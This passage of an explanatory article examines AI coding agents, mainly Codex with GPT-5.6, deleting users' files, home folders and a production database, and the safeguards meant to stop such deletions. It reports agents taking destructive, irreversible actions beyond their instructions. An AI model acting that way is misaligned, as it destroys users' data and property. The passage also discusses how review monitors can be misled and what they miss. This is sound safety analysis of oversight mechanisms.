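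Restricted credentials do the same for remote services. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. A token limited to staging might not have prevented it if Railway's system counted the shared volume as part of staging. Restrictions also fail if the agent can find a more powerful token elsewhere. OpenAI's guidance on persistent agents includes giving them their own identities, which lets a company limit an agent's permissions without limiting those of the employee it works for.

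In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, users who had lost files asked for simpler protections: a preview before large deletions, a confirmation before the agent deletes a folder and its contents, and use of the Recycle Bin. They also wanted the stop button to end a running command. A preview would have helped in the junction accident, since a list of 55,550 files is hard to mistake for one old copy with 7,332. It would have helped less at PocketOS, where it would have listed a single volume without showing what it held.

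Delayed deletion and backups don't depend on anyone noticing the error in time, so they help when the agent and user share a false belief. But they must be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that is short of disk space might empty the Recycle Bin itself. Railway's disaster backups were out of the agent's reach at PocketOS, though Railway didn't advertise them to customers, as Vaughan notes in *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (2026).

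### What a restore cannot undo

Restoring a backup can recover a database, but it can't undo a sent email or a payment. Restoring an agent to an earlier point can even cause it to repeat a payment. Payment services prevent duplicates by checking a key that identifies each request, so if an ordinary program sends the same request twice, the service pays only once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that an agent writes its request afresh each time, so the second request may have different wording and a different key. The restored agent has no record of the first payment, and the service treats the two requests as separate payments. To prevent this, the harness needs a record of completed payments that survives the restore.

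A restore can also leave the cause of an error in place. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the paper's 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Most of those agents were answering questions, so the proportions may differ for agents that run servers. But if an agent wrongly deletes a folder and still treats it as disposable after someone restores it, the agent may delete it again.

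### Replacing the user with a reviewing agent

Asking a person to approve every risky action becomes impractical in long runs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustration from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. Auto-review sent those 720 to a second agent, which approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections the working agent found a safer method, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

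These numbers also show why human approval is a weak safeguard. If the reviewer's judgement was right, a person in its place would have had to pick out seven bad requests from 720, and most people stop reading the requests long before they get through that many.

In tests with invented cases of overeager behaviour, including irreversible operations, the reviewer rejected 90.3%. A tenfold rise in exposure would cancel that benefit, and the figure may not apply to environment-state errors. A reviewer can tell that an agent is exceeding its instructions by comparing the action with the request. But if the agent asks to delete a staging volume to repair staging, the action fits the request, and the reviewer would have to inspect the volume to discover that it holds live data. Auto-review also does not check actions inside the sandbox, and OpenAI warns that testers managed to mislead it.

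OpenAI later tested the reviewer with two generations of models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The table shows how often each model failed.

| Model | Without Auto-review | With Auto-review | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% | 25% |

Astra had a lower failure rate without the reviewer than GPT-5.6 Sol had with it, which is good evidence for the optimists. But the reviewer removed a much smaller share of Astra's failures, lowering its rate from 2.4% to 1.8%. If it had removed 80%, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's rate would have been about 0.5%. Perhaps the failures that remain in a better model are the ones that also look reasonable to another model, though the drop from 2.4% to 1.8% could be chance unless the test had several thousand tasks. Even so, it is risky to estimate a new model's error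 rate with a reviewer by using a catch rate measured on an older model.

Reviewing one action at a time can also miss a problem that builds up over many actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. OpenAI explains that persistence gives such a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company restored limited access after training the model further and adding a monitor that reviews the whole run.

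### OpenAI's response to the GPT-5.6 deletions

In his July statement on the redefined `$HOME`, Sottiaux called the deletions extremely rare. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI still accepted that they should not happen, even with the protections off. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes the three measures Sottiaux announced: updating the wording of the developer message (the standing instructions that Codex gives the model), steering more users towards safer permission settings, and adding more safeguards to the harness. He also promised a detailed post-mortem. By 20 July, according to Vaughan, OpenAI had expanded Codex's detection of dangerous commands.

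An accident on 4 August showed that a written instruction forbidding a command can't guarantee that the command won't run. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a user asked Codex to go through the logs of earlier sessions. Codex wrote a command that put the name of a log file where the shell expects a program, so the shell tried to run the log line by line. The log began with Codex's own safety instructions, which included `rm -rf $HOME` as an example of a forbidden command. The example was in backquotes, which tell a shell to run the enclosed text first, so the shell ran it and deleted the home folder. Codex's command also discarded error messages, so nothing showed that it had gone wrong.

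The model may have interpreted the rule correctly, but it was wrong about how the shell would treat the file, and the destructive command came from the rule. A sandbox would have blocked the deletion without having to interpret the rule or predict the shell's behavior.

According to Daily News' summary *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, by late August OpenAI had told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and added reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent*, a Renascence news summary that relies on a report by The Decoder, adds that every deletion command now verifies its target first, and that OpenAI closed a route by which users could enter full-access mode by accident.

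The summaries differ on whether Codex checks every deletion or only high-risk ones. Either kind of check may miss deletions inside a script if it covers only the command that starts the script. The operating system can apply a sandbox's limits to the script as well. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces limits on files and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows.

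The ban on reusing variables addresses the most common cause of the July deletions, but it would not have helped with the folder named `~` or the Windows junctions. The fixes also don't cover every kind of damage. In a later complaint about GPT-6 Sol, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the GitHub user lasertiger put the cost at more than $10,000. This is one user's account, and the cause could be overreach as easily as a false belief. Outsiders can't judge how well the fixes worked without the rates of wrong deletions before and after August.

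### Whether trust leads users to remove safeguards

Critics often assume that people become less careful as models improve, and Anthropic's data gives this some support. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But these figures compare users with different amounts of experience and don't measure how the same person reacts to a better model. People who dislike the product may also leave early, and some of the rise may come from users gradually changing a default setting they never wanted.

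Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. That may be a good way to supervise programming, where most mistakes are reversible, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes a database in nine seconds.

There is better evidence that people remove safeguards because they find them a nuisance. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent approval requests push users into full-access mode or into writing rules that are far too broad. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command that begins with `python`, although a Python program can delete almost anything. One user had allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions. The user on OpenAI's forum who lost 240 GB had turned on full access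 because the sandbox made it hard to create files. If Renascence is right about the unintended route into full access, some users never decided to remove the safeguards.

If people remove safeguards mainly because they trust the models, every improvement in the models would weaken supervision, but if the main reason is inconvenience, people should keep a safeguard that interrupts them less. Auto-review stops for the user about 200 times less often than manual approval, and by April 2026 it accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside OpenAI. However, OpenAI's staff are an unusual group, and the company has an interest in showing that its product is popular. Trębacz and colleagues also found that more capable models made better reviewers, so better models can strengthen this safeguard. The claim that better models cause people to remove safeguards remains a conjecture,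 since nobody has published how users' permission settings change when a new model arrives.
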